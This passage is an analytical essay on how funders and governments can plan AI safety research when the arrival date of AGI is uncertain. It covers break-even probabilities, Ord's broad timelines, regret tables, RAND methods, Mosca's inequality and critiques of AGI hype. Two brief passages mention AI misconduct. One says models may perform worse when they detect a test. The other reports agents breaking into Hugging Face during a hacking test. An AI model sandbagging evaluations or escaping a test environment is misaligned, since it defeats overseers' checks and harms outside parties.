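So far f has been positive, but preparation can also do harm. Physics World reports that Szilard was later glad he had not started his search for a chain reaction in Britain in the 1930s, because success might have helped Germany to build the bomb first. Similarly, work that makes AI systems more reliable may also make them more useful, and so may bring forward the arrival of the systems it was meant to prepare for.

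Suppose the $100 million programme has a 60% chance of preventing 1% of the loss and a 40% chance of adding 1% to it. On average it prevents only 0.2% of the loss, so the break-even probability of AGI rises from 1% to 5%. If helping and harming are equally likely, the average is zero and no probability of AGI would justify the programme. A better forecast of the date would not change that. It would be better for the funder to spend a little on finding out whether the programme is more likely to help or harm, or to choose work that is less likely to backfire, such as developing better ways to measure what AI systems can do.

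Being unable to foresee the effects of acting counts against ambitious plans that depend on a long chain of guesses about how other people will react. It is not a reason to do nothing in general, because carrying on as before also has effects that nobody can foresee.

### Research and restrictions

A restriction usually costs far more than research. If one cost $50 billion and prevented 10% of the same $1 trillion loss, it would break even at a probability of 50%, compared with 1% for the research. Someone who gives the loss a 5% chance should therefore support the research but oppose the restriction. A restriction also limits what other people may do, so Narayanan and Kapoor want a justification that those people could accept.

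Mistakes about funding research are also easier to correct than mistakes about restrictions. A funder who learns in 2031 that the danger was imaginary can end the programme and lose only the money already spent, but a company that closed because of a restriction will probably not reopen. When two measures are equally good on average, the reversible one is better because people can use what they learn later.

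Some research can't be reversed, however. Once Joliot-Curie's paper was in print, nobody could take back the knowledge in it. Bengio and colleagues similarly point out that developers who publish an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can't recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. A study that might reveal how to build something dangerous therefore needs stronger justification than its budget suggests.

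Some AI companies make if-then commitments. The company promises in advance to introduce specified safeguards, or stop, if a model reaches a specified level of ability. The promise requires little of the company if the ability never appears, and people who disagree about dates can still agree on it. But most of these commitments are voluntary, and a model may perform worse when it detects a test, so the test could miss the ability that should trigger the response.

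The company also has to set the trigger early enough to build the safeguard in time. If a safeguard takes a year to build and the relevant ability doubles every seven months, the trigger has to be at about 30% of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every four months, as some recent estimates of time horizons suggest, the trigger has to be at 12.5%, when many people will still think the danger is remote.

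## How can research be planned when the date is unknown?

A funder can use a break-even probability to judge whether one project is worth its cost, but must also divide a fixed budget between projects that suit different arrival dates. Better safety tests for this year's models are most useful if AGI comes soon, while a new university department might achieve little before the mid-2030s.

### Broad timelines

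Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026 that planners should stop trying to settle whether timelines are short or long. His median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they had the wrong goals, and that are doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before the world reaches it.

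His main argument against a narrow range of dates is that well-informed people have disagreed about the date for years. They come from different fields, with evidence that no single person can judge. Anyone who holds a narrow range must think it very unlikely that those who disagree see the matter more clearly, but between two equally good experts, each has an even chance of being the one who does.

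A reader who trusts two experts equally should average their probabilities, not their dates. If one gives transformative AI a 70% chance of arriving by 2032 and the other gives it 10%, the average is 40%. If their median dates are 2030 and 2060, averaging those gives 2045, a year both may consider unlikely.

How much experts disagree is only a rough guide to how wide the range of dates should be, since they may be predicting different events or making the same mistakes.

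Ord also points out that individual forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. When Ord was writing, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave it only a 27% chance of happening by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" is a better summary of that forecast than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five years.

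Rob Wiblin questioned this evidence when he interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, published in August. He said forecasters like Kokotajlo have spent much more time modelling fast scenarios than slow ones, so their late dates may be little more than an admission that they don't know. He also said it was unclear whether those dates allow for difficult technology or for events such as a war. Ord replied that most planners need to know when the systems will exist, not when companies could have built them without delays.

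A forecast that assumes a ban on AI is right for anyone whose research needs time. If a ban delays AI by five years, a five-year project gains the time it needs. The same forecast is less helpful to someone deciding whether to campaign for the ban, because it makes the campaign look less urgent than it is.

Ord warns against two errors. The first is choosing the most convenient date in the credible range. A government minister who does this is like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. The second is waiting until the experts agree, which Ord expects to happen only when it is too late for anything but hasty, blunt measures.

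In the interview, he said the mayor should instead prepare an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, which would leave no time to build anything. The town should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, in case the eruption is ten years away. Planning for the average date would produce neither an evacuation plan nor earthworks.

### Hedging and slow projects

Ord recommends hedging towards early arrival, which means spending more on it than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. A funder who agrees might hedge by spending a third of the budget on that possibility, whereas spending nine-tenths would be a bet on it. Ord thinks governments and universities hedge far too little, but suspects that specialists in AI risk have started to bet.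 He says he can't be sure, because nobody has a full picture of what those specialists are working on.

Ord worries about betting because a late arrival would happen in a very different world. By 2035 there may be different leading companies, a different method of building AI and much stronger public feeling about it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is only nine years old. He therefore wants some researchers to work on ideas that don't depend on present technology or politics, and to spend less time following the daily news about AI.

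Ord also defends slow projects. A book takes about five years from the first idea to a real effect on readers. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, so it is still the better choice if it was originally more than 1.25 times as valuable as the quick alternative. Ord cites Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009, which has persuaded more than 10,000 people to donate part of their income. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI.

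The 20% discount is probably too small for most of these projects, because their benefits don't all arrive in year five. Suppose a new research field produces benefits evenly from its fifth year to its fifteenth, and that they stop when transformative AI arrives. On a lognormal curve with Ord's 10% and 50% dates, the field loses about 42% of its value, so it has to be 1.7 times as good as the quick alternative. Ord also chose successful examples, and many other charities and research fields never grew. His argument still holds despite both points when a slow project is several times better, but the founder of a new field usually can't know that in advance.

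### Does early work have more leverage?

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of Ord's essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave three reasons in a reply that Wiblin read out in the interview. First, he argued that each hour of work aimed at early arrival does more good, because few people are doing it, the situation is easier to foresee and the danger is greater. Second, he thought early arrival fairly likely, with a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Third, he expected this work to remain useful if AI came late.

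Ord accepted most of this, including that his own discount for late arrival had left out leverage, but he thought the reasons applied more to some people than to others. A theorist with no deadline may drift into unproductive questions, whereas someone working their way up to a senior government post has plenty of short-term goals. He also cited Yoshua Bengio, who is looking for a way to build AI with stronger guarantees of safety. Governments that become willing to delay superintelligence in ten years may be more likely to do so if a safer method is nearly ready.

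A simple model shows how far apart they are. Let q be the chance of early arrival. Count an hour of work aimed at late arrival as worth 1 if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early. An hour aimed at early arrival is worth m if AI comes early and t if it comes late. Early work is then the better choice if

m > (1 − q)(1 − t) / q.

If Ord's 20% chance of AI within five years is right, and early work is useless if AI comes late, early work has to be worth more than four times as much as work aimed at a late arrival. If it keeps half its use in a late arrival, it has to be worth more than twice as much. With a 50% chance, these thresholds fall from 4 and 2 to 1 and 0.5, so early work could be the better choice even if it is worth no more than the alternative. Greenblatt's 50% is for a somewhat different event from Ord's 20%, but most of their disagreement could come from the difference in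 probability.

Nobody has measured m or t. Greenblatt is probably right that few people are working on early arrival for the amount of work there is, but Ord says the same about preparation for the 2030s, and hardly anyone has listed what that preparation would involve. How well early work carries over also depends on what it produces. A test written for one company's current model may be useless in 2035, but the person who learned to write it will still have the skill.

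### Expected value and regret

Suppose a funder can spend a five-year budget on urgent technical work, on slow field-building, or equally on both. The payoffs below are invented, on a scale where 100 is the most any of the three programmes can achieve. The probabilities are also invented, though the first matches Ord's.

| Programme | AGI by the end of 2031 (20%) | 2032–2045 (40%) | After 2045 or never (40%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
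|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent technical work | 100 | 40 | 20 | 44 | 80 |
| Slow field-building | 0 | 80 | 100 | 72 | 100 |
| Half on each | 50 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 50 |

Field-building has the highest expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by probability. Regret is how much less a programme achieves in a given window than the best programme for that window would have achieved. If the funder chooses field-building and AGI arrives by 2031, the regret is 100, because urgent work would have achieved 100 and field-building achieved nothing. Under the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the funder chooses the programme whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the mixture. Field-building ranks last of the three under this rule, even though it has the highest expected value.

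The rule is attractive under deep uncertainty because it needs no probabilities. This is also its main weakness, because it gives a window with a one-in-a-million chance the same weight as one with an even chance, and someone still has to decide which windows to include.

Another weakness is that adding an option the rule rejects can change which of the other options it chooses. For example, the table could also include a long shot worth −10, 0 and 170 in the three windows. Its largest regret is 110, so the rule rejects it. But if AGI comes late, the best available result is now 170, so the mixture's largest regret rises from 50 to 110. Field-building's is still 100, so the rule switches from the mixture to field-building, although neither option has changed.

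Ord criticizes a different kind of regret, the fear of looking like a "chump", which he thinks puts people off slow projects. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined finishing a book after three and a half years, only for transformative AI to arrive while the publisher was typesetting it. He would feel awful, but the book could still have been the right choice given what he knew when he started. He says that no textbook on rationality recommends making decisions based on that fear.

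This seems right about feelings. Textbooks cover minimax regret, but "regret" there means a shortfall in results, and a planner could follow the rule without feeling anything. If transformative AI would be a catastrophe for an unprepared world, a funder has good reason to worry about that shortfall. It is cleaner to account for it by giving more weight to the payoffs in the early window, so that the probabilities still affect the decision.

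Funders also have reason to mix programmes because the first grants in each usually go to the best projects. The table instead assumes that half the money always buys half the benefit. If half the money bought 70% of each programme's benefit, the mixture's benefits would be 70, 84 and 84. Its expected value would be about 81, compared with 72 for field-building, so the mixture would be the best choice under both rules.

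The mixture can also be spread across different people's careers. Ord advises individuals to do the work they are best placed to do, and wants funders to check that the whole portfolio covers every plausible window. A government, unlike an individual, has to prepare for every window itself.

### Robust decision making

Planners at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed a method called robust decision making for planning under this kind of uncertainty. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes (2003) described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. The method starts with a plan and searches for the futures in which it fails, whereas a conventional analysis starts with the most likely future and looks for the best plan for it.

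1. The planners list the actions open to them, the things they can't control, the ways in which these affect each other, and the results they care about.
2. They use a computer model to run each candidate plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They look for what the failures have in common, such as early arrival combined with slow adoption of new safety methods.
4. They change the plan to deal with those failures, often by adding a hedge or a date for review, and run it again.
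5. When the remaining plans each fail somewhere, they work out how likely the bad futures would have to be for one plan to beat another.

In their main example, about economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century, no fixed policy did well in every future. A more successful policy set a near-term pollution target that governments could relax if it proved too expensive.

The table is a small example of this exercise. If the funder wants a score of at least 50 in every window, only the mixture qualifies, because field-building falls short when AGI comes early and urgent work falls short when it doesn't. Another plan, based on step 4, is to start with field-building, review after two years, and move the remaining three-fifths of the budget to urgent work if AGI then looks close. At best this scores 60, 80 and 100, for an expected value of 84 and a largest regret of 40. That beats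 all three original programmes on both measures, but only if the funder recognises an early arrival in time. If the funder misses the signs, the plan gives the same results as field-building alone.

Step 5 narrows the argument about dates to whether the chance of AGI by 2031 is above 37.5%. If the chance of later arrival is split evenly between the other two windows, urgent work has a higher expected value than field-building only above that threshold. Two funders who put the chance at 5% and 30% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should choose field-building. If their estimates were 20% and 50%, the disagreement would matter because they should choose different work.

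The method can't supply the payoffs, and its results are only as good as the model in step 2. For AI safety, no existing model of how research affects the outcome would satisfy most experts. Setting the minimum at 50 is also a judgement. A funder who set it at 65 would have rejected all three original programmes.

### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have faced the same problem for years. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, but experts disagree about when anyone will build one. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proposed a test that takes three numbers:

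- x, the number of years a secret has to stay secret;
- y, the number of years it will take to move to new encryption;
- z, the number of years until the quantum computer arrives.

An organisation should start now if

x + y > z.

Until the move is complete, the organisation still sends secrets under the old encryption. The last one goes out in year y and has to stay safe until year x + y. An enemy can copy each secret when it is sent, store it and read it when the machine arrives. If z is less than x + y, some secrets will get out too early, and every year of delay exposes more of them.

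A hospital might have to keep its records private for thirty years and need ten years to replace its systems. It should start replacing them now if a computer that can break its encryption will arrive within forty years. An expert who expects that computer in fifteen years and one who expects it in thirty-five can therefore give the hospital the same advice.

Governments have acted on this reasoning without agreeing on z. In 2016 the American standards agency NIST noted that the existing public-key system had taken almost twenty years to deploy, and concluded that preparation had to begin whether or not anyone could estimate when the machine would arrive. It invited cryptographers to submit new methods that year and published its first finished standards in August 2024. In 2022 the White House set a goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035, and Britain's National Cyber Security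 Centre later set the same deadline for completing the move to the new methods. Neither government had to claim to know when the machine would arrive to set its target date.

Adopting new encryption early was also risky. In July 2022 NIST kept a method called SIKE under consideration for standardisation. Within weeks two researchers in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, published an attack that broke one version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Anyone who had relied on SIKE alone would have been less safe than with the old encryption. Engineers can guard against this by using an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both.

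AI researchers can plan by adding the years a project will take to the years developers will need to adopt its results. A three-year project whose results take another five years to adopt needs eight years, so even a short project may need an early start.

The comparison is imperfect because a hospital that finishes its move late still protects all its later records, while safety research that arrives after the system it was meant for may protect nobody. If a project is worth doing, a long lead time is a reason to start it soon, but it also makes the project less likely to be worth doing, because the work may finish too late. Cryptographers also knew roughly what they needed to build, while in AI safety the eight years are themselves a guess.

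### Investments that pay off on any date

RAND applies similar thinking to AGI in a more recent report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). It recommends giving priority to investments that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or comes from an entirely different technology. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. For research funders, they include better forecasting methods and better measures of what AI can do. The report mainly synthesizes other people's work, and language models drafted most of it under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised the text.

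Its discussion of harms is more balanced than the usual argument that preparing too much is safer than preparing too little. The harm from preparing too much is less obvious than the harm from preparing too little, because nobody can count the inventions that a badly designed rule prevented. Sarma and colleagues also warn that, taken to extremes, the usual argument could justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

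Testing AI systems is a good example of a robust option, but a particular test may not last. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years of release. Funding a team that can keep writing new tests therefore has more lasting value than funding a single benchmark.

Such options may be too weak if AGI comes early. Sarma and colleagues concede most of this objection, writing that under the shortest timelines many of the preparations they recommend would not mature in time. A government testing office that takes three years to staff has no value if AGI arrives in two, so its usefulness does depend on the date. In the table, the mixture is the robust choice, but it achieves only half of what urgent work could by 2031. Sarma and colleagues respond that planners should start immediately, with quick actions first. That helps,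 but it means the robust portfolio still needs some work that makes sense only if AGI is close.

They still consider the date relevant to some decisions. Planners should base security and safety measures on the shorter plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability does far more harm than building a testing system too soon. Support for research and training should stay steady, since stopping and restarting it with every new forecast would be expensive. Governments can help workers as job losses appear, but they need years to set up the programmes for this.

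### Triggers instead of dates

Planners can also use triggers instead of dates, as AI companies do in their if-then commitments. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider a late date if an AI system independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or if more than half of AI research is automated.

Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that automatically trigger a preset response, however. AI has passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks whose designers expected them to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of these. People find it hard to specify the right threshold in advance and then disagree about whether a system has reached it. Sarma and colleagues would therefore use such signs only to prompt a fresh assessment. This avoids a foolish reaction to a badly chosen threshold, but also makes it easier for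 planners to explain the sign away and carry on as before.

Companies can also drop such commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company could not provide adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

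A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops alone, a less careful rival may take the lead. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause was always going to be hardest to keep when the race was close. Better tests would not have fixed this, because the company that would lose ground by keeping the promise was also free to rewrite it.

One company's revision doesn't show that every such commitment will fail. The new policy still requires Anthropic to publish reports on the risks of its models, and outsiders can make some use of them, as METR has done in its published criticisms. But a planner should not treat a voluntary pause as certain. If a research programme will be ready in time only when the leading companies stop at an agreed threshold, the funder should multiply the programme's value by the chance that they will stop.

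A research funder can make a more dependable promise, because releasing money for urgent work doesn't give competitors an advantage. The funder in the table could give the remaining three-fifths of the budget to an independent trustee and ask an outside testing group to judge whether AI has reached the trigger. The group might still be wrong, but the funder could no longer move the trigger to avoid changing the plan.

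## Does attention to the singularity take research away from better-supported problems?

The funder in the last section had already decided to spend a budget on preparing for AGI. Many critics object to that decision, because the same money and effort could go to problems that nobody doubts are real. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made an early version of this argument in 2007, when he was worried mostly about speculation on nanotechnology.

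### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) described a habit in debates about the ethics of human enhancement. A writer begins with something that might happen, such as a cure for ageing, then drops the "if" and claims that a consequence demands attention now. It is reasonable to say that if we could stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Nordmann objected to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is already complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

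He thought this wasteful because ethical concern is a scarce resource. Ethicists were discussing machines that might one day read thoughts, but he thought the electrodes doctors were already using in the brain to change patients' movements and moods deserved more of their attention. He preferred the public's approach to global warming, which was to check that the trend was real before looking for ways to stop it.

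Nordmann was especially suspicious of growth curves. Participants at one workshop on brain–computer interfaces heard that paralysed patients could spell out words at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, four years later. They thought patients might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Ordinary speech runs at about 800 letters a minute. Patients would have reached that speed in about 2013 if theirs had kept growing twentyfold every four years, but not until the 2670s if it had kept rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year.

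In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak clearly produce 62 words a minute, about 40% of the speed of conversation. The workshop's date was too early, but by much less than Nordmann's scepticism would suggest. He was right, however, that faster spelling is not a step towards reading thoughts. The implant decoded the woman's attempts to move her mouth.

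He also criticised Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that it was at least as unwarranted to assume AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite. Nordmann compared this to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. He was right that failing to rule something out doesn't make it as likely as not, but Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years, which takes little effort. Spending a research budget on that possibility needs stronger justification, and the action threshold described earlier is one way to decide how strong.

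The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann the following year that a rule against speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and would exclude some of the most important projects in ethics. In her view, ethicists should work on whatever most promotes what is valuable, whether the problem is current or hypothetical. A bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely.

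Suppose a year of an ethicist's work would do 10 units of good on a present problem, or 300 units on a speculative one if the technology arrives and none if it doesn't. At a 5% chance of arrival, the speculative work has an expected value of 15 units and is the better choice, but at 2% its expected value is only 6. Roache is right that a problem can deserve attention although it is speculative. Nordmann's complaint still matters, because a writer who drops the "if" is in effect treating a 2% chance as a certainty.

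Armin Grunwald took a position between them. He accepted that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he called it exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. On that view, regulators should not treat philosophical work on superintelligence as practical advice.

### AGI as the goal of AI research

Nordmann was writing about ethicists. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about AI research itself in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The sixteen researchers describe six "traps" that keep the field from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse. Few of their examples concern dates, but every trap can also distort a forecast, as the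 last column shows.

| Trap | What goes wrong | How it can distort a date |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume they share a goal | One forecaster's "AGI" has to assemble a model car, while another's only has to do office work |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to weak experiments | A researcher who never said what would count as general intelligence can present any benchmark record as a step towards it |
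| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one | Someone who counts only paid work may expect AGI sooner than someone who also counts raising children |
| Goal lottery | Incentives or luck select a goal that lacks merit | If AGI means a certain level of profit, its date depends on prices as well as on ability |
| Generality debt | Researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions | Nobody can score a forecast of a system that does "anything" until someone lists the tasks |
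| Normalized exclusion | Other disciplines and communities have no say in the goals | AI researchers predict when machines will replace doctors without asking doctors what their work involves |

The example about profit is real. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to consider AGI achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other, so the two could be met at very different dates.

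They first recommend stating scientific, engineering and social goals much more specifically. They also want the field to pursue many goals by many methods, for instance by spreading computing power more evenly instead of putting most of it into AGI. Finally, they want more disciplines, and the people AI affects, to help choose the goals.

They concede that a better definition of AGI might avoid the traps, but they think the word has acquired so much cultural weight that even careful use of it would feed hype. This may be too pessimistic. Forecasters have made some progress by replacing "AGI" with narrower events, such as the automation of AI research, which is their first recommendation.

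The paper argues against making AGI the aim of the field. It barely addresses whether anyone should prepare for AGI that other people are trying to build, and a researcher who expects AGI to be a disaster could accept all three recommendations. The history it recounts also supports some unfashionable work. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, while industry invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. If that was a mistake caused by too narrow a set of goals, the field should be wary of dropping long-term risk from its goals.

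### What AI researchers said in 2025

AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research, sixteen years after one of its panels expressed doubts about the singularity. Of the 475 people who replied, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and more than half were in North America.

In the survey's best-known result, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. TechSpot described scaling up as adding more data and computing power to current models. The question covered current approaches of every kind, though people often take the result as a verdict on large language models. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, while 23% chose AGI.

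These percentages may be based on answers from far fewer than 475 people. For example, only a little over 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions about reasoning. The respondents also replied before spring 2025, so they had not seen the systems of 2026.

Neither survey result is a forecast. A respondent could think scaling will fail and still expect a new method to produce AGI within ten years. The question about priorities made respondents choose between AGI and an acceptable balance of risks, though a developer could want both. Someone who works on the dangers of superintelligence would almost certainly have sided with the 77% who chose the balance of risks. The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers don't want AGI to be the top priority, but it can't show that they consider research on its risks a waste.

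### Hype without a deadline

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) suggests why investors fund AGI even though researchers disagree about what it is and whether anyone can build it. In ordinary hype, a company promises a product soon, and attention moves elsewhere when the product disappoints. In what he calls deep hype, the promise is that civilisation will be transformed at some vague point in the future. It can keep attracting money for years because nobody can check it now.

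Vagueness about the product also helps companies attract investment. AGI has no agreed definition, use, date or value, so each investor can imagine the version they find most attractive, and a company can change its story after a disappointment. Insulin had a narrow purpose, so a company that failed to produce it could not have claimed success at something else. The vagueness of AGI suits venture capital firms, which back unprofitable companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. These firms can also present a risky investment as a duty to humanity's future. Their money then makes the story more believable, which attracts more money.

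This argument plausibly explains how an uncertain date could be profitable and why some companies are in no hurry to define AGI. But it is theoretical and relies on statements by leading figures in the industry. It doesn't measure whether companies with vaguer dates raise more money than those with precise ones.

It also works poorly for early dates. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that hype normally works by making investors afraid of missing a brief opportunity. If an early date raises money by creating urgency and a late one raises it by avoiding checks, a critic could call any date hype. To show that a particular forecast is cynical, the critic needs further evidence, such as signs that the company privately expects a different date or keeps moving its deadline.

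### Do warnings of extinction distract the public?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop discussing an AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial, found the same dismissive attitude in a *Washington Post* article published a week later. Both sides made a claim about how people react to warnings, but hardly anyone had tested it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Studies 1 and 2 had 3,000 each, and half of those in Study 2 were British. Study 3 had 4,800, all American. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. One group read five items about existential risks, another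 read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely it was to do so within ten years, and how much it would matter.

The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who had read about existential risks than in the control group.

| Rating | Earlier study | Study 3 |
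|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After a correction for testing many hypotheses, only the two changes in the first row and the +0.18 below them were statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 narrowly missed significance. It is the only sign of distraction in the table, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for Study 3, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely. In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

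The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but they can't show what years of such headlines would do. Participants could also report more worry about every risk, whereas a newspaper editor or a legislator has to choose what to leave out. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones, which seems about as much as the evidence supports.

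*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as an example of a general rule that concern about one danger of AI tends to go with concern about others. The experiments support this rule only weakly, because the one significant increase in concern about immediate harm shrank when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test.

Present harms may arouse more public concern than the risk of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages for campaigns about AI and argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long. They think people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. Concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health.

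### Competition for money and researchers

Public concern about two problems can grow at the same time, but a grant spent on one can't be spent on the other. The experiments therefore don't show whether attention to long-term risk takes money, staff or time from other work.

At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables about risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers defended this focus by saying that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, so attention to long-term risk had not displaced these problems from American policy.

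Charities that work on AI's present harms did not lose their funding when the risk of extinction was in the news. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, an increase from $114,000 a year to about $443,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. These figures don't settle whether attention to extinction diverted money, because interest in every aspect of AI was growing and the charities might have received even more without the competition.

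There is no complete count of how much research goes to long-term risk. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that 1 to 3% of AI publications are on safety. Much of that work is about present systems, so the share for long-term risk is probably smaller. Spending is harder to measure because AI companies do a lot of safety research themselves and rarely publish what it costs.

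Even by the upper figure, safety research can be displacing only a small amount of other work across the whole field. If it accounts for 3% of papers and all its researchers moved to other AI topics, those topics would gain only about 3%. The effect could be much larger in a small field. If a university has two posts in AI ethics and gives one to a specialist in superintelligence, it halves its work on present harms.

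A grant takes money from other research only if the donor would otherwise have funded that research. If a donor gives $10 million to research on superintelligence, and a fifth of it would otherwise have gone to research on biased AI, then research on bias has lost $2 million. It has lost nothing if the donor would otherwise have given all the money to an art museum. Thorstad's complaint that the singularity hypothesis drew philanthropic money away from global health is therefore stronger than the complaint about distraction, at least for donors who were choosing between global health and superintelligence. His complaint concerns which cause saves more lives, and the donors could have chosen badly even if the dates they expected for the singularity were right.

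Researchers are harder to move between problems than money is. A computer scientist who tests language models for deception could probably test them for bias instead, so those two problems do compete for the same people. But a mathematician who came to AI because of superintelligence might otherwise have stayed in number theory rather than worked on bias.

### Research that helps either way

Some research is useful for both present and future systems, so work on the two doesn't always have to compete. Better methods for finding out why a model gave an answer could help expose a biased hiring system today and a deceptive superhuman one later. Protecting models from theft and reporting accidents are also useful for both.

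Events in 2026 have strengthened this reply. Critics had long called it speculative to worry about AI systems acting outside their developers' control. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. By Nordmann's standard, AI systems that escape from tests are now an acknowledged problem that deserves attention today.

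The attack supports research on isolating and monitoring AI agents, which would be worth doing even if AI progress stopped. It is not evidence for an intelligence explosion or for any predicted singularity date.

People who work on long-term risk also have an incentive to exaggerate how useful their research is today. A funder can ask what the research would achieve if AGI never arrived. A team that builds secure test environments can answer easily, but a team that studies how to divide the resources of other galaxies has to justify its work by the chance of a singularity.

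### The same rule for laboratories and investors

A rule against letting unproven dates guide research should apply first to the people who spend most on them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Nobody has proved that this is possible by then, but the company still has to hire staff and buy computing power with that date in mind.

A target differs from a forecast because a company can aim for March 2028 while thinking success unlikely. Setting a target also changes the chance of reaching it. Nordmann noted that Moore's law came roughly true partly because chip makers used it as a roadmap, and OpenAI's date may likewise help bring about what it describes. But targets direct money as forecasts do, and they can be just as wrong.

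Investors also act without proof. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a company that will return $1 billion if AGI arrives by 2035 and nothing if it doesn't. Ignoring interest, the investment breaks even if the chance of AGI by then is 1%. Preparing against a loss involves the same calculation, so an investor who makes it can't consistently dismiss safety research on the grounds that AGI is only a possibility.

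Private investors are risking their own money, and Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably hold private decisions to a lower standard than government ones, but some of the burden still falls on other people. AAAI reports that more and more AI researchers work for companies because the hardware is there, which raises questions about how universities will keep students and recruit staff. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that even top universities have only a fraction of many companies' computing power. If research on better-supported problems is short of people and hardware, the race to build AGI has probably taken far more of both than research on AGI's dangers has.

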